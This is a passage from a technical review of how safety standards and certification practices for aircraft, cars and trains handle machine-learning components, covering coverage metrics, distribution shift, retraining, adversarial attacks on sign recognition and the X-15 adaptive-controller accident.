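Now suppose the aircraft also has a learned pedestrian detector to protect ground staff while it taxis. The high-level requirement is easy to write: the detector must report every person within 50 metres ahead. The next step would be a low-level requirement in terms of pixels, which nobody can write.

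In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) get past this step by adapting an existing practice. Aircraft engineers often draw a control system as a diagram, which serves as the low-level requirement for the code. Dmitriev and colleagues use the trained network as that requirement. The network consists of simple arithmetic, so programmers can turn it into code, and a reviewer can match each operation in the code to one in the network.

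The trace therefore leads from the code back to the network and stops there. To get from the network to "report every person", the reviewer would have to identify which parameters make it report people and determine whether any of them also do something else. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practically impossible, because an algorithm set the parameters and people cannot tell what a parameter does from its value.

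Coverage fails differently, because the developer can easily reach the required figure but it means very little. The program carries out much the same multiplications and additions for every image, and only the numbers change. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of a network's code. A network with random parameters could score just as well. If training had taught the detector to ignore people in yellow jackets, no unexecuted line would reveal this. Researchers have proposed and experimentally tested measures that count activated neurons instead of executed statements.

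These problems do not prevent compliance at Level D, because DO-178C has no objectives there for low-level requirements or for coverage of the code's structure. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a developer could meet every Level D objective with a frozen network, though they did not consider networks that learn in service. Their result refutes any general claim that a learned component cannot meet the existing aircraft standard. But the network is no easier to trace at Level D than at Level A. The standard requires less at Level D because a failure would have only minor effects, so a detector that keeps an aircraft from hitting people would not qualify. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempted Level C with a learned component and found no relevant measure of how well tests cover the low-level requirements.

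### New rules for cars

IEC 61508 mentioned artificial intelligence long before the current wave of neural networks. The standard has four safety integrity levels, and its table of software architecture techniques marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at levels 2, 3 and 4. This entry covers programs that forecast or correct faults in the system while it runs, and the standard's explanation is about rules derived from the specification, not a network trained on images. Engineers sometimes cite the entry as a ban on machine learning, which overstates its scope. A developer may also still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they can justify it to an assessor. The same table marks dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself during operation, as not recommended at the same levels, and that entry applies more directly to a machine that changes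 itself.

The car industry has kept ISO 26262 and added ISO 21448, a standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers harm that occurs when nothing has malfunctioned. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains that ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Engineers work to find the unknown hazardous situations and make the known ones safe, until their evidence shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian in an unusual coat now falls under a standard, but engineers still have to discover that such a coat can cause the detector to fail.

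ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, directly addresses AI in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows that it covers the trained model, while ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and all conventional software. In a driverless taxi, ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network that detects pedestrians, and ISO 26262 would cover the programs that resize each camera image and operate the brakes.

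*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the new document's lifecycle as iterative but based on the V-model. Developers derive requirements for the AI system from several sources, including a definition of the inputs it may receive and the shortcomings found during use. They can therefore repeat the V-model's steps for each periodic update. The emphasis shifts from the code to the data and the development tools, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025).

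ISO/PAS 8800 still leaves two large gaps. *A Local Agentic AI Framework* notes that it states what developers must achieve but not how they should verify or measure it. More fundamentally, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already worked out how much risk is acceptable for the whole vehicle and converted this into error rates for the learned component. Nobody has done this for Level 3 cars, so developers who found no limit for their detector in Part 6 will not find one there either.

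ISO/TS 5083 extends the principles of ISO 26262 to vehicles that no longer rely on a driver as the fallback, and treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety evidence, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains.

The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and gives developers and assessors long lists of topics that the case should cover. Developers have to update the case as the product changes and as evidence from its use comes in. Because UL 4600 requires an argument rather than particular coding methods, a trained network does not break its rules, though it does break some of those in Part 6. Assessors have to use more judgement, because there is no coverage figure to check.

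### New rules for aircraft and trains

Aviation has moved more slowly. In 2021, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE published a statement of concerns (SAE AIR6988). The committee compared the existing standards with how developers build learned components. Dmitriev and colleagues report that the committee identified gaps and discussed ways to close them, but did not go through the standards objective by objective, as Dmitriev and colleagues did.

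The same committee is writing the standard meant to close those gaps, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) reports that the standard went out for open consultation in 2025. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that EUROCAE still listed it as a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

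The draft replaces the single V with a W. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that engineers design and validate the model in the first V, then implement and verify it on the aircraft's hardware in the second. The model must stop changing before the second V begins, so the process suits a frozen model or a tested update but not learning in service. DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, still govern much of the work.

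Once published, the standard should give companies an accepted way to comply with the rules that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing. EASA's 2024 guidance applies to models that developers train and freeze before approval. The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI has a similar effect.

Railways have even less guidance. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that they still lack the norms needed to certify AI, and recommends borrowing from cars and aircraft, where it says explicit requirements support engineers' work. This somewhat overstates aviation's progress, since its main standard for AI is still a draft.

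### Two laws that allow learning in service

European Union law is more open to machines that change. The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers factory robots and many mobile machines, but not ordinary cars or aircraft. If machine learning gives a safety component what the regulation calls "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in foreseeable ways. The manufacturer must also set limits for the safety functions, and the machine may not change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while learning.

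The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so lawyers can argue about whether a frozen model has any. The answer may determine whether a company needs the independent assessment.

The AI Act covers a wider range of systems, though it leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval rules. Providers of high-risk systems must assess conformity before sale and again after any substantial modification. A system that never stopped learning might need endless reassessment, so Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires limits on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from.

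Both laws allow learning in service if somebody sets the limits first, roughly as already happens with a car engine's fuel correction. This is practical for a factory robot that learns faster movements, since a programmed monitor can keep it inside a marked space. It is much harder for a pedestrian detector. A provider could promise a maximum share of pedestrians missed, but would then have to measure that share in service, where nobody labels the images.

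| Rules | Status in October 2026 | What may change after approval |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Published 2024 | New versions, using shortcomings found in service |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Published 2020, later revised | Whatever the developer can justify in an updated safety case |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (aviation) | Draft | New versions that go through the process again |
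| EASA guidance | Issued 2024, formal rules in preparation | Nothing in service, since the model must be frozen |
| FAA roadmap | Released 2024 | New versions after safety assurance |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted, applies from January 2027 | Behaviour in service, within limits that the manufacturer sets |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | In force, with duties applying in stages | Behaviour in service, if the provider described the changes in advance |

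### What engineers say about their work

Researchers have also asked engineers how the standards work in practice. Their studies record which tasks engineers find difficult but do not count accidents, and a machine that is very hard to certify can still be safe. The three studies of the car industry all come from Sweden, and some companies appear in more than one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of separate industries would be.

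Borg and colleagues held six workshops with industry and then surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, of whom 20 worked on cars and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organization considered learned features particularly difficult to verify and validate, and only ten thought their organization was well prepared. Asked about specific challenges, 29 rated robustness extremely important. For a detector of animals on the road, the workshop participants took robustness to mean that it should neither miss an animal nor cause braking when there is none, even at dusk, in rain or in glare.

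None of the practitioners claimed to be an expert in machine learning, and eight said they knew nothing about it. Those who knew more attached greater importance to the networks' opacity (a correlation of 0.61) and to the enormous number of possible inputs (0.54), which is the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity explained their worries. These figures are only suggestive, because there were few respondents and they were recruited through the researchers' contacts and LinkedIn.

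One aerospace manager in the survey pointed out that people were working with neural networks 30 years earlier. The literature review in the same project supports him. Of the 64 papers it found, 29 appeared between 2002 and 2007, and most of those concerned adaptive flight controllers. Borg and colleagues concluded that car makers could learn from the aerospace industry. They also noted that none of the solutions in those papers addressed how to specify requirements, which the practitioners considered important.

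For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people connected with five companies, including a car maker, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications company. They sorted the 17 challenges they identified into six groups, one of which was unsuitable safety standards. Five of the ten interviewees said the standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing learned models.

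In one of their examples, a requirement might call for training images that contain a road, without specifying what kind of road. A developer told to collect data in varying weather asked what that meant, and another asked "how much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" A principal engineer complained that ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but only a process for software, the same gap the Swedish workshops had found in Part 6.

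Companies often respond by leaving the learned model outside the safety argument and putting a conventional monitor around it. The interviewees accepted this reluctantly. One objected that safety should come from the model and the monitor together. Another said that a monitor used as a second opinion reduces the share of objects the system reports correctly, and that cars have little computing power to spare for it. Engineers also have to protect the monitor from interference by the less trusted model, which complicates the design.

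Some of the difficulty comes from suppliers withholding information rather than from learning itself. Four interviewees described the model as a black box. One first said that nobody could say anything about a network's inner behaviour, but later explained that the supplier did not want to reveal the details. Heyn and colleagues recommend less restrictive protection of intellectual property. A contract could give the car maker access to the model and the training data, but the car maker still could not trace a requirement through the parameters.

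The most recent of the three studies, by Saeeda and Abraham, is about change. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed three researchers and 13 practitioners from companies such as Volvo, Scania, Aptiv and the driverless-car developer Cruise. They borrow the idea of debt from software engineering, where a shortcut today means extra work later. In their account, developers retrain a model or add an ability, such as predicting where a cyclist will go, before anyone updates the written requirements. The documents then no longer match the system, and testers check it against outdated criteria. Software updates also arrive faster than engineers can recertify them, so unfinished validation piles up.

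Conventional changes cause part of this debt. A camera with a different field of view requires new calibration whether or not a network processes its images. An engineering manager reported that crash-safety tests, once set by the European programme Euro NCAP alone, now differ from country to country. The published quotations often describe fast-changing technology without mentioning missing documents or skipped tests, so the link between retraining and debt depends partly on how Saeeda and Abraham interpreted the interviews. They give no figures for the size of the backlog or any failures it has caused.

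Researchers who develop verification methods see a broader problem. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a June 2024 workshop in the Netherlands, concludes that the assurance of autonomous systems remains unresolved. The 30 participants, most of them from universities, discussed 11 cases, including a robot arm for catching space debris, a drone for inspecting mines and an assistant for sorting emergency patients. Much current work copies the methods for ordinary cyber-physical systems, and the participants thought that full autonomy would require a "step change" in how engineers understand and apply verification.

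The same report supports part of the opposing view. It attributes some of the difficulties to companies rarely using techniques that academics know well. Training and better tools could remedy this without new theory. Farrell and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their points apply to conventional systems, and that some match long-standing engineering principles. They consider those points more pressing when a machine makes decisions with little or no human oversight.

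## Laboratory experiments on coverage, changed conditions and retraining

A single random input can execute every line of a neural network's code, so the coverage record that DO-178C requires provides almost no information about a learned detector. Researchers have tried counting neurons instead of lines, and have tested whether this measure finds faults. Other experiments concern the embedded engineering practices of setting the conditions of use in advance and checking that a change has not broken anything that used to work.

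### Full coverage from two tests

Branch coverage, which DO-178C requires at Level B, is hardly any stricter. A ReLU network runs the same check on every neuron, and almost any image gives some neurons a positive number and others a negative one, so one test usually takes both branches.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a replacement, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates beyond a chosen threshold. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) objected in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few training images can bring neuron coverage to 100%. They illustrate this with a small network that takes two numbers as input and has two layers of three neurons each.

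| Input | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0, 2.1, 0.5 |

Each of the six neurons is above zero in at least one row, so these two tests achieve full neuron coverage. But six neurons can be on or off in up to 64 combinations, and these tests produce only two of them.

Larger networks can be just as easy to cover. If every image activated a random half of the neurons, ten images would miss only about one neuron in a thousand. Neurons in real networks are sometimes more selective. In *DeepXplore*'s measurements, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The threshold probably explains part of the disagreement, since Sun and colleagues count a neuron as active whenever its value is not negative. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep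 Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the same test covers four of six neurons with a threshold of 0 and only one with a threshold of 0.75. Nobody knows which threshold is right, so testers can change their coverage figure by choosing a different one, without running another test.

Sun and colleagues proposed stricter criteria, modelled on the Level A rule that each condition must be shown to change the outcome by itself. For the simplest criterion, testers look for two inputs where changing from one to the other switches only one neuron in a layer on or off, and also switches a neuron in the next layer. They then attribute the change in the second neuron to the first.

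Their example network also shows why the analogy is imperfect. When the input changes from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1), the first neuron in the first layer switches off, and the first neuron in the second layer falls from 0.8 to −14 before the ReLU sets it to zero. Under the criterion, the first switch caused the second. But the second-layer neuron adds twice the value of the first neuron and subtracts seven times the value of its neighbour. The neighbour rose from 0 to 2, which does not count as switching, yet it accounts for 14 of the 14.8 points of the fall. Unlike a true-or-false condition, a neuron can affect the outcome without switching. Sun and colleagues knew that tracking only on-off switches misses some of what a network does, and added three criteria that also count large changes in value.

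### Whether coverage leads testers to faults

Sun and colleagues tried their criteria on ten small networks that read handwritten digits with at least 97% accuracy. With the simplest criterion, their software found tests for 87% to 100% of the required pairs of neurons. Between 6% and 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, meaning two inputs that look nearly the same to a person but get different labels. This is weaker evidence for coverage than it looks, because the software also made the two inputs in each pair as similar as it could, which anyone searching for adversarial examples would do even if they had no interest in coverage.

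Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) made this objection to the whole line of research in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout the fine subdivisions that coverage criteria create, but natural images were very sparse there. They concluded that earlier successes came more from searching for adversarial examples than from high coverage.

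Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the experiment that could separate the two. They started from two standard algorithms for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. If coverage helps to find faults, test suites with higher coverage should contain more successful adversarial examples. The researchers generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks, the largest of which had 563,210 neurons. Six networks sorted digits or small photographs, and two predicted the angle of a car's steering wheel from pictures of the road. For each of three qualities of a test suite, the researchers obtained 64 correlations with coverage:

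| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Finds adversarial examples | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising coverage was more likely to harm a test suite than to improve it much. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not call the measure useless and note that they measured correlation, not causation. They also counted only adversarial examples as faults. A detector can miss a pedestrian in an ordinary, unaltered image, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, note that studies of coverage have hardly looked at failures of this kind.

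Work since 2020 has not strengthened the case for coverage metrics. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which retraining networks on tests chosen to raise coverage increased coverage but did not improve the networks' quality. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compared several criteria and found that many hardly changed with how varied a test suite was or how many defects it could detect.

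Kim and colleagues examined one of the most advanced criteria, Neural Coverage, which other researchers had presented in 2023. Without using a threshold, it measures how widely the neurons' values spread and how they vary together. However, extra tests can lower the coverage. For example, if two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that does not raise the coverage, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the coverage varied by up to 10.42%. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

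They also tested whether a set of images with a better coverage score finds more faults. Of 101 networks into which software had inserted typical programming and training mistakes, the original test images exposed 44 as faulty. A set of slightly altered images, which the inventors of Neural Coverage had assumed to be weaker, exposed 46. The difference is far too small to show that the altered images are better, but it casts doubt on an assumption that the inventors had used to rank their criterion above its rivals. Kim and colleagues would prefer to compare criteria on real faults, but report that nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of them.

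Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research in which code coverage was not a good guide to fault detection in ordinary programs either. But aircraft engineers also use code coverage to find code that no requirement calls for. Neuron coverage cannot serve this purpose because no individual neuron has a requirement of its own.

Counting activated neurons also cannot reveal what the training data left out. A detector trained without pictures of wheelchair users may have no neurons that respond to wheelchairs, and a test set with the same gap could still activate every neuron. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues more generally that high coverage may only mean that the test images share the biases of the training images. This objection would apply even to a perfect measure of activity inside the network.

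### Ten aircraft and an unfamiliar fire

Embedded engineers write down the conditions of use and then test within them. A learned component has a second boundary, set by its training, which the written conditions do not show. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with road signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain of a car made for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the car may still fail to recognize the sign if it appeared in only a few training pictures. The car may also fail to recognize a third sign, again inside the domain, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and those settings happened to work poorly for that sign.

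A covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the right answer for each input the same. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on daytime pictures receives many more dark images at night, but it should still label the pedestrians in them as pedestrians. The machine itself can also cause the shift, for instance if its camera becomes blurred or a mounting begins to vibrate.

*Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) measured what such changes do to a learned controller for a federation, or "system of systems". In the German Aerospace Center simulator they used, five seaplanes and five electric aircraft fight a wildfire in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. Every ten minutes, a neural network, the coordinator, gives each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas, and the aircraft then picks its own target. One scenario reproduces the January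 2025 Palisades fire in California, and the other is an invented fire in the Pyrenees. The researchers trained one coordinator for each place, on 150,000 fires there, froze both, and tested them on the same 1,000 new fires per place. For comparison, they tested random tactics and a fixed rule that sends the electric aircraft to protect water sources and the seaplanes to protect urban areas.

| Method | Palisades fires contained | Pyrenees fires contained |
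|---|---|---|
| Coordinator trained on Palisades | 98.1% | 6.2% |
| Coordinator trained on Pyrenees | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| Fixed rule | 87.4% | 7.5% |
| Random tactics | 87.9% | 5.5% |

Most of the drop from 98.1% to 6.2% has nothing to do with learning, because the fires in the Pyrenees scenario overwhelm the ten aircraft whatever tactics they use. The fixed rule's performance falls almost as far. The lead over random tactics is a fairer measure. For the coordinator trained on Palisades, this lead shrinks from about 10 percentage points in Palisades to less than one in the Pyrenees. The coordinator trained on the Pyrenees keeps a lead of nearly 8 points in Palisades.

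A plausible reason is that Palisades was too easy to learn much from. Random tactics already contain most fires there, so the coordinator seldom had to choose well. Çetinkaya and colleagues also tested a third scenario, the Greek island of Salamis, scoring each fire on a scale that approaches 1 when the damage is small and turns negative when the fire escapes. The coordinator trained on Palisades averaged 0.38, below both random tactics at 0.42 and the fixed rule at 0.59. A coordinator trained on Palisades and the Pyrenees together averaged 0.82, although it had not been trained on Salamis either.

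Much smaller changes in conditions could also do harm. The researchers trained another coordinator in the Pyrenees on fires that always started at the same point, and it scored 0.93 on such fires. When the fires could start anywhere within an area of 4 square kilometres, its score fell to −0.07, below the 0.02 scored by the coordinator trained on varied starting points. Tests that used only the original starting point would not have revealed this drop.

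Weather had a different effect. The researchers made Palisades 5 °C hotter, lowered the humidity by 10 percentage points and increased the wind by 20%. The scores of the three main learned coordinators fell from between 0.94 and 0.97 to between 0.33 and 0.38. The fixed rule fell further, from 0.85 to 0.15, so the learned coordinators' lead grew. They had learned something useful about fires in such weather without training in it, but people living nearby would have been in far more danger than the ordinary test suggested.

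These results come from a simulator in which the coordinator has perfect information and every aircraft obeys. The study reports one training run for each coordinator, so its statistical tests account for random variation in the fires but not in training. The coordinators also receive a code that identifies the scenario, and in a new place this code has a value that they did not receive in training. Some of the loss may come from that input alone. Rueß had warned that machines may behave unexpectedly when they move from a simulated world to the physical one, which is a larger change than any tested in the study.

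The experiment nevertheless supports including the hard cases, a practical rule that conventional test engineers would recognize. The coordinator trained in both places matched each specialist in the place where that specialist was trained, without needing extra simulated fires. It did not need a complete description of Salamis to do well there. Yet Çetinkaya and colleagues could find out which training would carry over only by trying it, and they could not have predicted the Palisades coordinator's failure elsewhere from its excellent results in Palisades.

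### Noticing that conditions have changed

If developers can't train a machine for every condition, it might at least detect unfamiliar ones and respond cautiously. Some changes are easy to detect. A thermometer and a wind gauge would have shown that the weather in Palisades was outside the training range. To detect an unusual coat, the machine has to compare the current image with the training images or measure how uncertain the network is. Hodge and colleagues review many such methods, called out-of-distribution detection, and want developers to use them during development as well as on the road.

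False alarms limit how useful a detector of this kind can be. Suppose that it catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that one image in a thousand is unfamiliar. At ten images a second, an hour of driving gives:

| | Images per hour | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 36 | 34 |
| Familiar | 35,964 | 1,798 |

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. A taxi that braked at each one would be unusable, and probably dangerous to the cars behind it. Engineers can program the taxi to brake only after several alarms in a row, since a truly strange object stays in view for more than one image. But a harmless reflection that triggers the detector also stays in view, and waiting leaves less distance for braking.

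Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would not determine what the machine should do next. In the firefighting study, a monitor could have handed control to the fixed rule whenever conditions differed from those in training. This would have raised the Palisades coordinator's score from 0.38 to 0.59 on Salamis, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.15 in the hot weather at Palisades. Both sets of conditions were unfamiliar, yet the coordinator was still the better choice in the hot weather. Handing over control is safe only if engineers know that the fallback works well in the new conditions. Stopping is usually a safe fallback for a metro train, but firefighting has no equivalent.

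### A more accurate version with new mistakes

When developers find such a weakness, they usually collect more data and retrain. Conventional engineers follow any change with regression testing, rerunning the old tests to check that what worked before still works. If a test that passed before the change now fails, programmers look for the mistake in the lines that changed.

Retrained networks routinely fail some tests that their predecessors passed. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these cases negative flips: inputs that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They can occur even when the new version is more accurate overall. Take an invented test set of 10,000 images, each with one pedestrian:

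| | New version finds the pedestrian | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version finds the pedestrian | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old version misses | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 95% to 96% because the new version corrects 250 old mistakes and makes 150 new ones. The negative flip rate is 150 out of 10,000, or 1.5%. This rate cannot be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone, because they are compatible with anything from 0 to 400 negative flips, depending on which images the new version misses.

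It matters who is in those 150 images. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs, and that the old version found 190 of them. If 80 of the negative flips are in this group and the new version corrects none of the group's old mistakes, it finds only 110. Detection of wheelchair users falls from 95% to 55%, yet the developer could truthfully advertise the release as an improvement.

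A network's answer can flip without any error for the engineers to find. Training usually begins with random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two networks can be equally accurate but disagree about many images. The inputs at which a network's answer flips change with each training run. Since there is no line of code to correct, engineers usually retrain the network, which may produce other flips.

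Yan and colleagues propose training the new network partly to imitate the old one, with more weight on the images that the old one got right. This makes the update behave more like a conventional software update and can reduce negative flips, which are images that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. But imitating the old network too closely would also preserve some of its mistakes.

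Regression testing therefore transfers quite well. A developer can run both versions on the same recorded images overnight, count the flips and inspect every one. The rule that a single new failure blocks the release no longer works, because a retrained detector might never be released under it. Somebody has to decide which failures are acceptable, and for whom. The comparison also covers only the recorded images, so it can't by itself justify the assumption that the new version is no worse on the road. The methods for carrying old driving records forward depend on that assumption.

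### Learning one task and losing another

A network can lose much of what it has learned if developers train it on new material without the old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a network that learned to add one to a number, then largely lost that ability while learning to add two. This happens because ordinary training changes whichever parameters reduce the error on the current examples, including those that earlier tasks rely on.

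Çetinkaya and colleagues may have seen it in their simulated aircraft. They trained a coordinator on 75,000 Palisades fires followed by 75,000 Pyrenees fires, and compared it with the one that had practised both together:

| Training | Score in Palisades | Score in the Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades first, then the Pyrenees | 0.941 | −0.006 |
| Both together | 0.973 | 0.018 |
| Only the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 |

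Although it had trained on 75,000 fires in Palisades, the first coordinator did no better there than one that had never trained there. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that it had partly forgotten its training. They do not report its score in Palisades at the moment of the switch, so they can't show how much it had learned and then lost. It had probably learned a good deal, since the coordinator trained only on Palisades reached its best level after about 50,000 fires. The first coordinator's lower score in the Pyrenees is more likely due to its having had half as much practice as the specialist. Forgetting would not explain that score, because the Pyrenees came last.

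A developer who releases periodic updates can largely avoid the problem by mixing old data with the new. The data centre has room to keep the old data, and regression tests would expose a serious loss before release. A machine that learns in service, however, gets its examples in whatever order they occur. A self-driving taxi might spend six months on dry roads and then have to drive on ice. It could store some old examples and retrain on them, or limit changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks. Both methods help, but engineers would still need to test the old skills regularly while the taxi is in use. Conventional embedded software never needs this testing, because a brake controller's instructions stay the same even if it has not braked on ice for months.

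### Attacks through data and sensors

In a conventional embedded system, an attacker usually has to reach the software, for instance through a network connection or a maintenance port. Engineers can secure these access points and make the device accept only programs with the manufacturer's digital signature. An attacker can also deceive the sensors. Researchers showed in 2017 that sound could make some accelerometers report movement that was not happening. But an accelerometer sends only a few numbers to a rule that engineers understand, so they can list the false readings that matter and check for them. TRW did this by mounting two airbag sensors in opposite directions.

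Learning gives attackers a way to interfere before the product exists. Because training data determine a network's behaviour, anyone who can alter enough of the data can change the behaviour without touching the program. Developers often gather images from the internet, outside suppliers or customers' cars, and cannot check each one carefully. They may then follow the correct procedure for signing and installing the finished network. The signature proves that nobody has changed the file since release, but does not show whether someone tampered with the training data. An attacker could even try to produce a network that behaves normally in every test and fails only when a particular pattern appears.

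Attackers can also target a car from the street by changing what its camera sees. Many academic experiments have altered the appearance of road signs so that a network overlooks them or detects signs that are not there. Most of these experiments attacked networks that the researchers had trained themselves, which left open whether cars on sale were vulnerable.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system but mostly failed against others. The overall success rate was much lower than the academic literature had suggested.

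One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, using conventional software around the network. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work in every image as the car approaches. Suppose the attack works in 90% of images, the car takes 30 images on the way, and success in each image is independent of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is then 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. In practice neighbouring images are similar, so the true chance would be higher, but still well below 90%.

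The same memory makes false signs more of a problem. If a fake speed limit fools the network in only 10% of images, there is about a 96% chance that it will do so at least once in 30 images, and the system will store a sign that does not exist. Engineers could require several detections before the system accepts a sign, which would make it harder to fake a sign but easier to hide a real one. They can set the number for each kind of sign according to which mistake is worse, much as TRW's engineers made an unintended firing less likely than a late one. Missing a stop sign is usually worse than detecting a false one, but a false stop sign on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision.

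## Machines in service: accident investigations and crash records

When researchers attacked the sign-recognition systems of production cars, the conventional software around the neural network seems to have blocked many of the attacks. But in several accidents, the surrounding software, or the people responsible for stepping in, made a small fault much worse. Investigators can reconstruct these accidents second by second, but to learn how often a machine fails, they also need records of the flights and journeys on which nothing went wrong.

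### The X-15's adaptive controller

NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15 rocket plane 199 times between 1959 and 1968, reaching 354,200 feet and 4,519 mph. Near the top of a climb, the air was so thin that moving a control surface had almost no effect, while lower down the same movement turned the aircraft sharply. The controller's gain, the number it multiplied an error by to calculate a command, therefore had to change during flight. Pilots of the first two aircraft selected the gains themselves, but the third, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted them automatically.

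The MH-96 set its gain by a simple rule, which Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). Instability tended to appear as a swing lasting about two seconds, so the controller filtered its own output for swings at that rate. It raised the gain when the swings were smaller than a threshold and lowered it when they were larger. This was a very narrow form of learning in service. The controller adjusted one number for each of the three axes of rotation and kept it close to the highest value at which the aircraft was stable. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two aircraft or higher.

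On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reports that one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Engineers had bought the motor off the shelf. According to NASA (2015), the experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, so the engineers assumed it would be safe at any altitude.

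Adams reported two malfunction lights. The data reaching the ground had become erratic, but the flight controller kept telling him that he looked "real good". His main attitude instrument had two modes, and he probably mistook which one it was in. The nose drifted sideways, and nearly four minutes into the flight Adams reported that the aircraft was in a spin. It came out of the spin after three turns, in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, at 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

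Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum, a level it can reach in thin air, but they had considered the oscillation harmless by itself. The MH-96's rule for adjusting the gain depended on the control surfaces following their commands, but surfaces already moving at full speed fall behind.

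The adaptation destroyed the aircraft but did not start the accident. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control, as the procedure required. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had abandoned the mission when the first malfunctions appeared.

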